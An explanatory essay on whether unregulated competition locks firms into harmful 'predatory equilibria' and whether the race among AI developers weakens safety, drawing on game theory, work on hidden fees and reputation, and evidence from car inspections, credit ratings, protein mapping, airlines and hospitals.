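# Does unregulated competition lead to harmful conduct, and does the race to be first make AI less safe?

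## What is a predatory equilibrium?

A predatory equilibrium is a stable state of a market in which firms profit by harming customers, rivals or outsiders, and no firm would gain by stopping alone. The phrase is not an established technical term. It expresses the worry that when competition has no rules, firms that behave decently can lose business to firms that don't, until all of them behave badly. In 2026 the heads and employees of several leading AI companies made much the same argument about their own industry. They said that each company hurries because the others do, and that safety suffers, although all of them would prefer to go slower.

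Judging that argument takes a few ideas from economics and game theory, starting with why most economists would expect the opposite.

### Why economists expect competition to help buyers

A seller who charges too much or sells poor goods loses customers to one who does neither. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) applies this old argument to AI, writing that firms competing for customers have a reason to lower prices, improve quality and invest in new technology. As an example of what can happen without rivals, Corrigan notes that AT&T invented the answering machine and the speakerphone while it held the American long-distance telephone monopoly, but kept both off the market for fear of undermining its own business.

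The formal version uses Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody could become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. According to the textbook CORE Econ, a perfectly competitive market that affects only its buyers and sellers reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome. This is a fairly weak kind of success, since an outcome in which one person owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient. But it does rule out the case where everybody, firms included, would prefer some other outcome and can't reach it.

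The result needs conditions, and three of them matter here.

- Nobody has market power. Every firm and every buyer is too small to set the price, and an unhappy buyer can go to another seller.
- Buyers know what they are buying.
- There are no externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the action. The standard example, which CORE Econ also uses, is fossil fuel: its price typically covers the cost of extracting and distributing it but not the cost of global warming.

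All three conditions support the same mechanism, in which a buyer notices something bad and takes their money elsewhere. A buyer who can't tell a safe battery from a dangerous one won't notice the danger. A neighbour whose house burns down because of somebody else's battery was never a customer, so they have no money to withdraw. A monopolist's customer has no other seller to buy from.

No real market fully meets these conditions. In *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics*, Stiglitz (1991) discusses a theorem he proved with Bruce Greenwald about economies with imperfect information and missing markets (for instance, there may be no insurance against a certain risk). Every real economy fits this description. Such economies are not even "constrained" efficient, meaning that a government that knew no more than the traders could in principle still improve on the outcome. The theorem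 shows that competition does not guarantee efficiency, but it does not show that most markets are predatory. How far a given market departs from the ideal, and in which direction, is an empirical question.

### Nash equilibrium, and a dilemma with numbers

The term "equilibrium" here comes from the mathematician John Nash. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) defines it as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe this with an "announcement test": if all the players announced their choices at once, none would want to reconsider. The definition doesn't require the outcome to be good for anyone. Nash also pointed out that a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so a bad equilibrium may exist alongside a better one.

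The best-known bad equilibrium is the prisoner's dilemma. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran it as an experiment in January 1950. Albert Tucker later made up the story about two prisoners and a prosecutor. Here is a version with firms.

Alder and Birch both sell home batteries, and buyers can't judge fire safety. If both firms run full safety tests, each earns $50 million a year. A firm that skips the tests gets its new model into shops months earlier, and if its rival is still testing, it takes $20 million of profit from that rival. Skipping also leads to fires, which scare people away from all home batteries, so each firm that skips costs Alder and Birch $10 million each. The table lists Alder's profit first.

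| | Birch tests | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests** | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| **Alder skips** | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

If Birch tests, Alder earns 50 by testing and 60 by skipping. If Birch skips, Alder earns 20 by testing and 30 by skipping. Alder does better by skipping in both cases, and Birch faces the same payoffs, so both skip and earn 30, though each would prefer the 50 they would have earned if both had tested. But "we both test" fails the announcement test, because each firm would want to skip if it heard that the other will test.

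A hasty firm takes profit g from a careful one (20 here), and each firm that skips does damage d to both itself and its rival (10 here). Skipping therefore changes a firm's own profit by g − d, whatever the rival does. If both skip, the gains cancel out and each firm ends up 2d worse off than if both had been careful. So the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma exactly when g > d > 0.

If d is larger than g, self-interest alone keeps both firms testing. This matters for AI because a disaster might ruin the developer along with everyone else, so a model of an AI race must include a reason for a developer to run that risk.

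If the fires hurt only the neighbours and sales never suffer, d is zero, and both firms skip and still earn 50. The harm is just as stable as before, but neither firm regrets skipping or has a reason to sign an agreement to stop. A predatory equilibrium therefore need not be a prisoner's dilemma. The neighbours' losses are an externality and don't appear in the table, so the firms would make the same choices whether those losses came to $5 million or $500 million.

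Suppose a regulator charges a penalty f to any firm that skips. Skipping then pays only if g > d + f, so any penalty above $10 million ends it. Both firms should welcome this rule, since it takes them from 30 back to 50.

Holt and Roth report that players often managed to cooperate at least to some degree in Dresher and Flood's experiment and in a great many since, so the table should not be read as a forecast of what people will do. But the equilibrium analysis shows that such cooperation is fragile, because each player could gain at any moment by breaking it. Later experiments also found it to be fragile.

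### Who is the prey?

Economists have used the words "predatory equilibrium" before, but for theft. Wittenberg (2022), in *Predatory equilibria*, models two people who divide their resources between producing things and laying claim to whatever the pair has produced, by force or by gentler means such as litigation and lobbying. Player A's share of the total is

$$\frac{s_A^m}{s_A^m + s_B^m}$$

where s is the strength of each player's claim and m is what Wittenberg calls decisiveness. When m is close to zero the two split the product about evenly whatever they do. When m is very large the stronger claimant gets nearly all of it. For two identical players the equilibrium comes out neatly: each puts a fraction m/(1 + m) of their resources into claiming. At m = 1 that is half. At m = 3 it is three quarters, and the pair produces only a quarter of what it could. There are no firms or customers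 in this model, but it does show how a contest in which a small edge brings a large reward can pull effort away from useful work.

In a market, "predatory" can refer to three different victims, and arguments about AI often slide between them.

George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call a market a "phishing equilibrium" when sellers take every profitable chance to exploit buyers' weaknesses. Akerlof explained the idea in an interview with the IMF.

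Predation can also target rivals, which is its usual meaning in competition law. An early version of *The Economics of Predation* defines predatory pricing as a deliberate strategy of pricing aggressively to eliminate competitors. Typically the firm sells below cost until its rivals leave, then raises its prices. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary competition. Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014), in *The Economics of Predation*, study an industry where a firm's costs fall as it gains experience, so a low price may be meant to drive out a rival or just to gain experience sooner. They found that predation-like equilibria typically coexist with much milder ones, and that making firms ignore the predatory motive when they set prices can change the outcome a lot, because it removes the predation-like equilibria. Rey, Spiegel and Stahl (2025), in *A Dynamic Model of Predation*, model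 an established firm that faces one potential entrant after another. In the working-paper version, the market ends up in one of three states: the established firm tolerates the entrant, it preys and nobody enters again, or it preys and newcomers keep entering for a quick profit before they leave.

The remaining victims are outsiders, people who neither made nor bought the product. The harm to them is an externality, and it is often a risk rather than a certain loss.

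The same conduct can help some people and harm others. An AI company that sells its service below cost may hurt its rivals while its customers benefit from the low price. A company that releases a model that is very good at breaking into computers may serve its customers well but harm everyone else who owns a computer. People who say that the AI race endangers safety are mostly thinking of harm to outsiders, and to the developers themselves insofar as a disaster would affect them too.

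### Harm without ill will

Competition can cause harm that nobody intends, as in the battery example. Holt and Roth describe a real case, the market for clerks in the American federal appeals courts. Some judges tried to hire good law students slightly before their colleagues did, and the colleagues responded by hiring earlier still. Eventually judges were making offers two years ahead, based only on first-year grades, though both judges and students widely thought this a bad way to choose. This is a race to the bottom, in which competitors respond to one another by lowering a standard step by step. The judges tried a year-long moratorium on hiring, but Holt and Roth expected it to fail in the long run because a pause doesn't remove the incentive to hire early. Hospitals had the same problem with medical students and dealt with it by changing the rules. Applicants and hospitals now send ranked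 lists to a central clearinghouse, so hospitals no longer gain anything by hiring early.

Predatory pricing doesn't require predatory intent either. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025) simulated sellers as learning programs that adjusted their prices by trial and error to raise their own profit. One seller learned to price its rivals out of the market when its costs were set at certain values, but at other values all the sellers stayed in and there was no incentive to prey.

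AI developers describe their own situation in a similar way. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies (those training models at or near the highest capability yet reached), describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this "the classic prisoner's dilemma". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that a commercial race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his company aimed to start a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety.

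Such statements show that many insiders believe they are in a dilemma, or want others to believe it. They can't show that the payoffs actually create one, because a company that simply liked its chances of winning could say the same things. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom and points out that Amodei's company is currently ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they chose. They haven't slowed down, which one would expect both from well-meaning firms in a trap and from firms that prefer to race. Telling the two apart requires looking at the incentives and at what the companies have done.

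### The argument about AI as a chain of claims

Spelled out, the case that competition makes AI less safe runs through five claims:

1. Competition can reward harm.
2. Being first pays. A company that gets to market ahead of the others gains something lasting from it.
3. One firm takes most of the market, so second place is worth little.
4. Developers therefore trade safety for speed.
5. Rules or agreements could change this.

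In the battery example, claim 1 is that g can be larger than d in a real market. Claims 2 and 3 are reasons to think that g is large for AI in particular. Claim 4 is that developers have responded as Alder and Birch do, and claim 5 is that somebody can put a workable f in place.

Each of these can be false while the others are true. Competition may reward harm in some trades without rewarding speed. Being first may be very profitable even in a market that several firms continue to share. One firm may take the whole market, but it may be a latecomer that learned from the pioneer's mistakes, in which case hurrying was pointless. Developers may have strong incentives to cut safety and still not do it, because they fear lawsuits, losing customers, or causing a disaster.

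The argument also doesn't depend equally on every claim. If claim 3 is true, the race is fiercer, but a head start of a few months could be worth a dangerous shortcut even in a market where five companies survive and do well. Refuting claim 3 would therefore weaken the argument without defeating it. Claim 4 is essential, because without it the argument establishes an incentive but not any harm.

Claim 5 is the most hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. The usual objection is that rules apply to only some of the competitors, and Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear China would take the lead if only the American side slowed down. The battery firms show why this objection is serious. If Alder faces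 a $15 million penalty for skipping tests and Birch faces none, Alder goes back to testing and earns $20 million, less than the $30 million it made when both firms skipped. Birch keeps skipping, earns $60 million, and sells more of the batteries that catch fire.

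## Why would competing firms harm their customers?

In the battery example, both firms skipped their safety tests because buyers couldn't tell a tested battery from an untested one. Some economists think buyers have weaknesses like this almost everywhere, and that competition more or less guarantees that some firm will exploit them. Others reply that a firm that treats its customers badly will lose them.

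### Phishing for phools

*Nobel Laureate Economists Say Free Market Competition Rewards Deception and Manipulation*, an extract from Akerlof and Shiller's 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*, makes the pessimists' case, though both economists call themselves admirers of free markets. To "phish", in their sense, is to get someone to do something that benefits the phisher but not that person. A "phool" is anyone who falls for this. Some phools act on deliberately misleading information, as shareholders of the energy company Enron did. Others misread the facts, or know them but can't act on them. Mollie, a hotel reservations clerk in Las Vegas, knows she will lose at the slot machines but plays until her money is gone.

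Akerlof told the IMF that the book grew out of conversations with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who remarked that psychology is about human error and economics is about equilibrium. Putting the two together gives an argument in four steps:

1. Anybody can enter a line of business, and people with money to invest look for unusual profits.
2. Buyers have weaknesses, so some of them will pay for things that leave them worse off.
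3. A weakness is a chance for profit like any other, so somebody takes it.
4. A firm that holds back loses business to the firms that don't, and its managers tend to lose their jobs to people with fewer qualms.

Strether (2015), in *Angling for Dollars*, quotes the book's comparison of markets to supermarket checkouts. Shoppers join whichever line looks shortest, so the lines end up about equally long. Similarly, investors pick whichever business looks most profitable, so unusual profits soon disappear, including those from exploiting people.

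The first three steps are fairly convincing, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. Akerlof and Shiller report that gambling machines appeared around 1893, and that by 1899 the *Los Angeles Times* reported them in almost every saloon, which shows how quickly entry can work. But a saloon keeper who refused to install a machine would still have had drinkers to serve. Refusing would have been ruinous only if the machines drew those drinkers to other saloons, for instance because the takings let those saloons cut beer prices.

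Shiller seems to have something like this in mind. He told ProMarket that competition makes phishing stronger, because a firm with narrow margins can't afford to try giving up the tricks. So the fourth step needs a link from exploitation to price, and two older pieces of economics provide one.

### When decency costs money

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) assumes that a business owner values ethical conduct and that such conduct is a "normal good", meaning that people want more of it as their incomes rise. If a rival cuts its costs by doing something unethical, the market price falls. The ethical owner then earns less and so will spend less on behaving ethically.

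Suppose a pair of shoes costs $10 to make with adult workers and $8 with children, and sells for $11. An owner who refuses to hire children gives up $2 a pair but still earns $1. Then, without anyone becoming greedier, other factories hire children and the price drops to $9. Refusing still costs the owner $2 a pair, but now the owner loses $1 on every pair.

The argument predicts that competition between firms spreads harmful conduct that saves them money, as Shleifer's treatment of corruption shows. An importer who bribes a customs officer to charge less duty has lower costs, and can undercut honest importers until they bribe too. Neither party has any reason to report the bribe. But an official who demands a bribe for a permit that the firm was already entitled to raises the firm's costs, so competition between firms doesn't spread the practice, and the firm has a reason to complain. (Competition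 among officials for lucrative posts can spread both kinds of bribery.) Shleifer extends the argument to companies that inflated their reported earnings during the technology bubble, which let them raise capital more cheaply, and to universities, where commercial activities bring in revenue instead of cutting costs.

In the shoe example, customers benefit from cheaper shoes, and any harm falls on the children. Shleifer's mechanism therefore explains harm to workers, taxpayers and other outsiders better than it explains harm to buyers. He also doesn't assume that everything people condemn is harmful. He points out that for some poor families, the alternative to child labour is malnutrition.

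Despite his examples, he expects competition to improve behaviour in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer societies will pay more for ethical conduct. That may well be right about child labour, but it offers little reassurance about harms that occur before the growth does.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute one part of the pessimistic view, that competition erodes suppliers' morals by giving them the excuse that if they don't do something harmful, someone else will. In their model, intense competition does not crowd out consequentialist ethics, which judges an act by its results. However, they find that it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits, which is close to what Shleifer would expect.

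### A hotel with a hidden fee

The usual counterargument is that an honest rival can win customers from a firm that exploits them. If a hotel hides a fee, another hotel can advertise that it has none. If guests were fully rational, the hidden fee wouldn't survive even without the advertisement, because guests would assume that any price a hotel hides is high.

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows how this answer can fail. The example below is a variant of the paper's hotel example.

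A hotel spends $100 to supply a room. It advertises the room at $80 and charges $40 for extras such as parking and telephone calls, which cost it nothing to provide. Half the guests don't think about the extras when they book, and end up paying for them. The other half expect the fee and avoid it by bringing a mobile phone or taking taxis, an inconvenience they would pay $10 to avoid. On average the hotel takes 80 + ½ × 40 = $100 per room, so it breaks even. An honest rival then opens next door and charges $100 with free extras.

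| | Hidden-fee hotel | Honest hotel |
|---|---|---|
| **What a naive guest expects to pay** | 80 | 100 |
| **What a naive guest really pays** | 120 | 100 |
| **What a wary guest bears, counting the trouble** | 90 | 100 |

The honest hotel attracts no guests. Naive guests choose the first hotel because they compare its price of 80 with the honest hotel's 100. Wary guests know what the first hotel is doing but also prefer it, because the naive guests are paying for their discount.

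Now suppose the honest hotel runs advertisements that warn people about the fee. Even if the advertisements are free and everyone who sees one understands it, the honest hotel gains nothing. A naive guest who learns about the fee becomes a wary guest, who compares $90 at the first hotel with $100 at the honest one and stays at the first, $30 better off than before. The first hotel loses a $40 fee. Teaching customers to avoid a trap makes them less profitable without bringing them to the firm that taught them, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing."

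A big enough campaign would eventually end the discount, since the hidden-fee hotel can't keep charging $80 if hardly anybody pays the fee. But under perfect competition the honest hotel would then only break even, so it still has no reason to start the campaign.

The first hotel can't drop the fee either. If it drops the fee and keeps its price at $80, it loses $20 a room. If it drops the fee and charges $100, its guests leave for a hotel that still advertises $80. This is the missing fourth step of Akerlof and Shiller's argument, and it doesn't require anybody at the hotel to get rich. Each naive guest overpays by $20, each wary guest comes out $10 ahead, and the difference, an average of $5 per guest, is lost to the trouble of avoiding the fee.

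The result depends on the numbers. Write c for the cost of the room, F for the fee, e for the trouble of avoiding it, and α for the share of naive guests. Competition pushes the advertised price down to c − αF. A wary guest bears c − αF + e, which is less than the honest price c exactly when

$$\alpha > \frac{e}{F}$$

Here e/F is 10/40, so the trap is stable as long as more than a quarter of guests are naive. If only a fifth were naive, the discount would shrink to $8. Wary guests would then bear $102 in total, $92 for the room and $10 to avoid the fee, so they would move to an honest hotel at $100. In Gabaix and Laibson's equilibrium for that case, hotels publish the fee and cut it to $10, the cost of avoiding it.

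Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that many customers are naive. Only 3 percent of printer owners in one study claimed to know the cost of printing when they bought the machine, and about half of respondents to a British survey had no idea what their own bank charged for common services. Customers do learn, and people pay less in bank fees the longer they have held an account. Gabaix and Laibson therefore expect each fee to start out hidden and expensive and end up visible and cheap. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new fees.

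Educating customers can also backfire on a firm more directly. If a mutual fund company explained to its customers that picking stocks doesn't work, they would switch to index funds, on which it earns very little. A printer company that drew attention to the price of ink might persuade some people not to buy a printer at all.

However, this model describes a particular kind of harm. A wary guest can avoid the fee and keep the discount, but a wary battery buyer can't do the same with the risk of fire, at least not for $10 worth of trouble. If Birch could convince people that Alder's batteries catch fire and its own don't, many of them would switch, so Birch would profit from educating them. With hidden dangers, the problem is more whether buyers can find out about them and whom they should believe.

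### Where does it stop?

Critics of *Phishing for Phools* mainly complain that its argument seems to imply more harm than actually occurs. Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for Econlib, says that it treats buyers as if they would pay any price and the supply of phishers as if it were unlimited. If that were so, he says, everybody would have spent all their money on useless products, and it would be sensible to avoid buying anything. He argues that competition, cultural norms and regulation together ensure that mostly decent firms survive in many markets. Akerlof and Shiller don't deny that markets often work, he points out, but they give no criteria for predicting which ones won't. Kling also observes that the vast majority of people walk past the shops in their opening example, Cinnabon, a chain that sells cinnamon rolls where travellers will smell them.

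The Cato Institute's review points to other forces that might stop firms from harming their customers. It argues that buyers who have to look after themselves are likely to become better negotiators, and that defenders of markets have always recognised that markets depend on institutions such as the rule of law. It also notes that regulators can be phished, which Akerlof and Shiller admit, but they don't explain how to prevent it.

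Critics who aren't admirers of free markets have complaints too. Cass Sunstein, in The New York Review of Books, accepts that phishing is profitable and that firms that abstain may be at a disadvantage, but he finds the idea vague and wonders whether it leads to any testable prediction. He suggests that markets might divide into phools and sophisticated buyers who avoid the phishermen. In the hotel model, sophisticated buyers instead choose the hotels that phish. Strether, who likes the book a great deal, couldn't find a formal definition of phishing in it.

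The critics seem right about the book. Akerlof and Shiller acknowledge that social norms put "some brakes" on phishing, but they don't say how strong those brakes are. Their complaint is weaker against the underlying idea, because Gabaix and Laibson give a stopping point for hidden fees, and a researcher could in principle measure α, e and F.

In *Phorced to phish*, D'Qrill and Hendricks (2018) analyze markets with both honest and dishonest traders. They use evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread or die out in a population, and conclude that honesty can be an advantage under certain circumstances. An older paper works out one set of these circumstances in detail.

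### What a reputation costs

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask when the hope of future sales is enough to keep a firm honest. They assume that no court enforces promises about quality, that buyers can judge quality only after buying, and that managers place no value on honesty as such, all of which make cheating more likely. They also assume that buyers talk to one another freely, which favours honesty because a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period.

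The threat of losing future sales doesn't deter cheating if competition has pushed the price of a good product down to the cost of making it. An honest firm then earns nothing beyond its costs, so it has no future profits to lose, while cheating brings a gain today. Klein and Leffler conclude that firms will always cheat at the perfectly competitive price. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality, so the better product disappears from the market even though people would have paid for it.

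What keeps a firm honest is a margin. Suppose it earns m on each unit above its costs, could save s on each unit by cheating, and sells the same number either way. A cheat gains s once and gives up m in every later period. At an interest rate of r per period those later margins are worth m/r today, so honesty pays when

$$m > rs$$

Suppose Alder could save $200 on each battery by using cheaper cells that are more likely to catch fire. If buyers find out within a year and the interest rate is 5 percent, a margin of just over $10 a battery is enough to deter Alder from doing this. If the fires take ten years to show up, interest over the whole period comes to about 63 percent, and the margin has to be about $126. It would have to be larger still if Alder could also expand its sales while cheating.

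Klein and Leffler describe the extra payment as protection money that buyers pay for quality. Competitors can't easily undercut it, because informed buyers take a low price as a sign of poor quality. Instead, new firms enter and compete away the profit by spending on things that would be worthless if they lost their customers, such as an expensive sign, a carpet cut to fit one shop, or advertising. This spending serves as collateral, so firms can still keep their promises in a market with many competitors and no excess profits overall.

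Reputation stops deterring cheating if everybody knows when the firm will stop trading. In the last period there are no future sales to protect, so the firm cheats. Buyers expect this, so treating them well in the period before would not protect sales either, and the firm cheats then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If the end date is uncertain, reputation can still work.

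### When each side is right

The optimists have the better case for things that people buy often and can judge after using them. The Claremont Review of Books criticizes Akerlof and Shiller for treating all advertising alike, even though some products are easy to replace if they are unacceptable. Someone who buys a bad shirt because of an advertisement, for example, won't buy that brand again.

Kling makes an exception for mortgages, where he thinks most borrowers lack the knowledge to choose well and can be exploited. This fits Klein and Leffler's conditions, because people take out few mortgages in a lifetime and many may never discover that they overpaid. Medicines with slow or rare side effects are hard for buyers to judge for a similar reason. Akerlof and Shiller cite an estimate that the painkiller Vioxx caused between 26,000 and 56,000 cardiovascular deaths during its five years on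 the American market.

Reputation doesn't protect naive hotel guests either, because wary guests know about the hidden fee and will still recommend the hotel to their friends. For charges like this, the pessimists are right whenever α is larger than e/F, no matter how many firms compete or how cheap advertising is.

Competition can help or harm customers. It thins margins, which does little more than lower prices when buyers can see what they are getting. When they can't, thinner margins also weaken a firm's reason to be honest because it has less to lose, and this matters more than the number of firms. Shleifer reaches a similar view about moral pressure, which can work on a company like Nike, whose brand earns it extra profit, but does little to a subcontractor that is barely surviving.

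The optimists' mechanisms do little to protect people who aren't customers. Klein and Leffler's buyers punish a firm that lets them down, but someone who gets good shoes at a low price hasn't been let down, even if the factory mistreats its workers. Unless customers care enough about those workers to pay more for the shoes, only the law and the owner's conscience limit the cost-cutting Shleifer describes.

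A race to be first may weaken the protection that customers do have. In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm behaves well because it expects to sell the same sort of thing to the same people for years. They note that a firm needs a smaller margin to stay honest if it expects its sales to grow, which should help in a young industry. But a firm that believed the next product would settle the whole contest would think much more like a firm in its last period.

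## What has competition done to standards in other industries?

Economists have measured whether competition lowers standards in a handful of industries. Garages that test cars for pollution, agencies that rate bonds and biologists who map proteins seem to have done worse work where they faced more competition. English hospitals that faced more competition did worse under one set of rules and better under another.

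### When customers want a lower standard

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The owner usually wants the car to pass, even if its emissions are too high. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't attract customers by charging less, but it can by being lenient. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, found that owners whose cars fail are 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. The garage may also lose their repair work, which is worth far more than the test fee.

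Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests from 2007 to 2010 at more than 11,000 garages, and counted the other garages within 0.2 miles of each one, or about two city blocks. Each extra garage nearby was associated with a rise of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points in the share of cars that passed. Since 93 percent of cars pass anyway, that is about one more pass for every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first nearby rival seems to have had roughly three times that effect.

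A difference in the rules for older and newer cars gives some evidence that the link between rivals and pass rates isn't just due to garages clustering where people look after their cars better. A mechanic can wipe the fault codes from a car's computer before the test, but some of the car's self-checks then stay "unset" until somebody has driven it for a while. Inspectors could accept two unset checks in cars up to model year 2000 but only one in newer cars, so wiping the codes worked better on older cars. The link appears for the older cars and nearly disappears for the newer ones, as one would expect if mechanics were wiping codes, although older cars also differ more in how well their owners have kept them. The link is also missing for luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around.

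Bennett and colleagues also compared ordinary garages with 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Those stations didn't become more lenient when other garages were nearby. But in the same regression their pass rates fell by about 0.8 percentage points per neighbour, a much bigger effect than at ordinary garages. Competition for customers can't explain that fall, so something else about crowded locations, or about the fleets based there, must be affecting the results, which makes this check weaker than it looks. Bennett and colleagues say their findings don't definitively establish cause.

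If Bennett and colleagues are right, reputation works in this market much as the optimists describe, but the customers want a false result, and other people breathe the exhaust. They roughly estimate that competition led garages to pass at least 39,000 cars over four years that would otherwise have failed. New garages responded to nearby rivals more strongly than established ones did, and about three quarters of the new garages closed within two years.

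Bennett and colleagues cite research by Jason Snyder, a co-author, on American liver-transplant centres. Centres with competitors put patients in intensive care unnecessarily, which made the patients look sicker and moved them up the waiting list. Because other centres did the same, the gains cancelled out, and patients' health ended up about the same as if every centre had been honest.

### Ratings that the rated company pays for

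A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them, and investors use the rating for free. The company wants a high rating, while investors want an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business for decades, but a third agency, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines how Moody's and Standard & Poor's behaved as Fitch grew.

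Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare industries while removing the general trend and the permanent differences between them. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with higher ratings from the established agencies, equivalent to moving one company in five up one step, such as from A− to A. When they compared each company only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances, the effect shrank to about one company in nine.

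The higher ratings might have been deserved, so the study also compared default rates. In one estimate, where Fitch's share was low, companies with "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with "investment grade" ratings. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely, so investors could learn much less from a rating about a company's risk of default.

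Becker and Milbourn favour the explanation that the agencies had less future profit to protect when they had more rivals, which fits Klein and Leffler's theory. Agencies also rate many bonds ten or even twenty years before the money is due, so it takes a long time to discover their mistakes.

This result is less certain than the one about garages. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. That finding casts doubt on the claim that agencies inflated ratings, though it doesn't explain why ratings became worse at predicting default. The evidence on government bonds is also mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher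 ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

Becker and Milbourn also point to related industries where competition helped. When Standard & Poor's began rating insurance companies, which only one agency had rated before, the ratings became more informative. Competition has also had good effects among analysts who forecast company earnings. Investors pay these analysts indirectly and soon find out whether the forecasts were right.

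### Racing to publish

Biologists who work out the three-dimensional structure of a protein get more credit if they publish it first. Of the cases here, theirs is the most like a race between AI developers, because they compete on time. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with objective quality scores for every structure, such as the finest detail the experiment could resolve.

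The study first estimated each protein structure's "potential", meaning how many citations it could be expected to attract given what scientists knew about the protein beforehand. It then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 60 percent more likely to end up in a race between teams. Scientists finished them two and a half months sooner, on projects that otherwise took about 1.8 years, but the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the 24th percentile.

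Important proteins might be harder to map. To account for this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job is to map a wide range of proteins and who publish papers on only about a fifth of them. The quality of these groups' work also fell somewhat as a protein's potential rose, but much less than other groups' did, and they spent longer on the promising proteins rather than rushing. Subtracting their pattern from everyone else's leaves a drop in quality of 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the public groups may also care a little about being first.

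They also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Some were told that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that this was very unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, and the others said 17. Expecting a rival reduced planned quality checks by only 3.4 percent overall, and by 5 to 10 percent for the more substantial ones, such as repeating the main experiment. People may not like to admit in a survey that they would skip checks, so the true effect could be larger.

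People hurry because they fear a rival, whether or not one exists, and that fear seems to be more common than actual rivals. The biologists put the chance of a competing team at 57 percent even when the imagined project was destined for a middling journal, while about 8 percent of structures in the archive were in a race. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a team that gives up may leave no record.

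A moderate reward for being first was evidently enough to make people rush. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same archive, found that the winner gets more attention but not all of it, and that a beaten team is only 2.6 percent less likely to publish.

Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality by mapping the same proteins again, at about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. This cost should be weighed against the benefit of having each structure a few months earlier, which is real if the structure is good enough to use. But about 35 percent of the structures from ordinary labs were too coarse to meet a suggested threshold for designing drugs.

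### Airlines and thin margins

In 1978 the United States began to let airlines choose their own fares and routes. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its safety rules, but critics feared that airlines would skimp on maintenance to afford lower fares.

Airline accident rates kept falling during the price wars, which is good evidence against the worst fears about competition. But aircraft, engines and air traffic control had been improving for decades, so competition may still have done harm by slowing the fall in accidents.

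Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) tests the mechanism more directly by comparing 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Lower profits went with more accidents, especially at the smaller carriers. Airlines under financial pressure therefore seem to become somewhat less safe, as one would expect if thin margins weaken a firm's reasons to be careful. This doesn't show that deregulation made flying more dangerous overall, which also depends on how much deregulation reduced profits and how well inspectors did their work.

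Evidence from a wider range of companies suggests the opposite. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) reports that companies under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Companies that misbehaved did worse in their product markets afterward, but the effect was statistically significant only for those with competitors. That makes sense if customers dislike the misconduct and can buy elsewhere, whereas customers at New York garages like it.

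### Two kinds of hospital market

England's National Health Service has made its hospitals compete under two different sets of rules. In the 1990s, local public agencies bought care for patients and negotiated prices with hospitals. Propper, Burgess and Green found in *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (2004) that heart-attack patients were slightly more likely to die at hospitals with more competition. Propper, Burgess and Gossage found in *Competition and Quality* (2008) that competition also shortened waiting times. The agencies could see prices and waiting times, but hospitals' death rates were not public until 1999.

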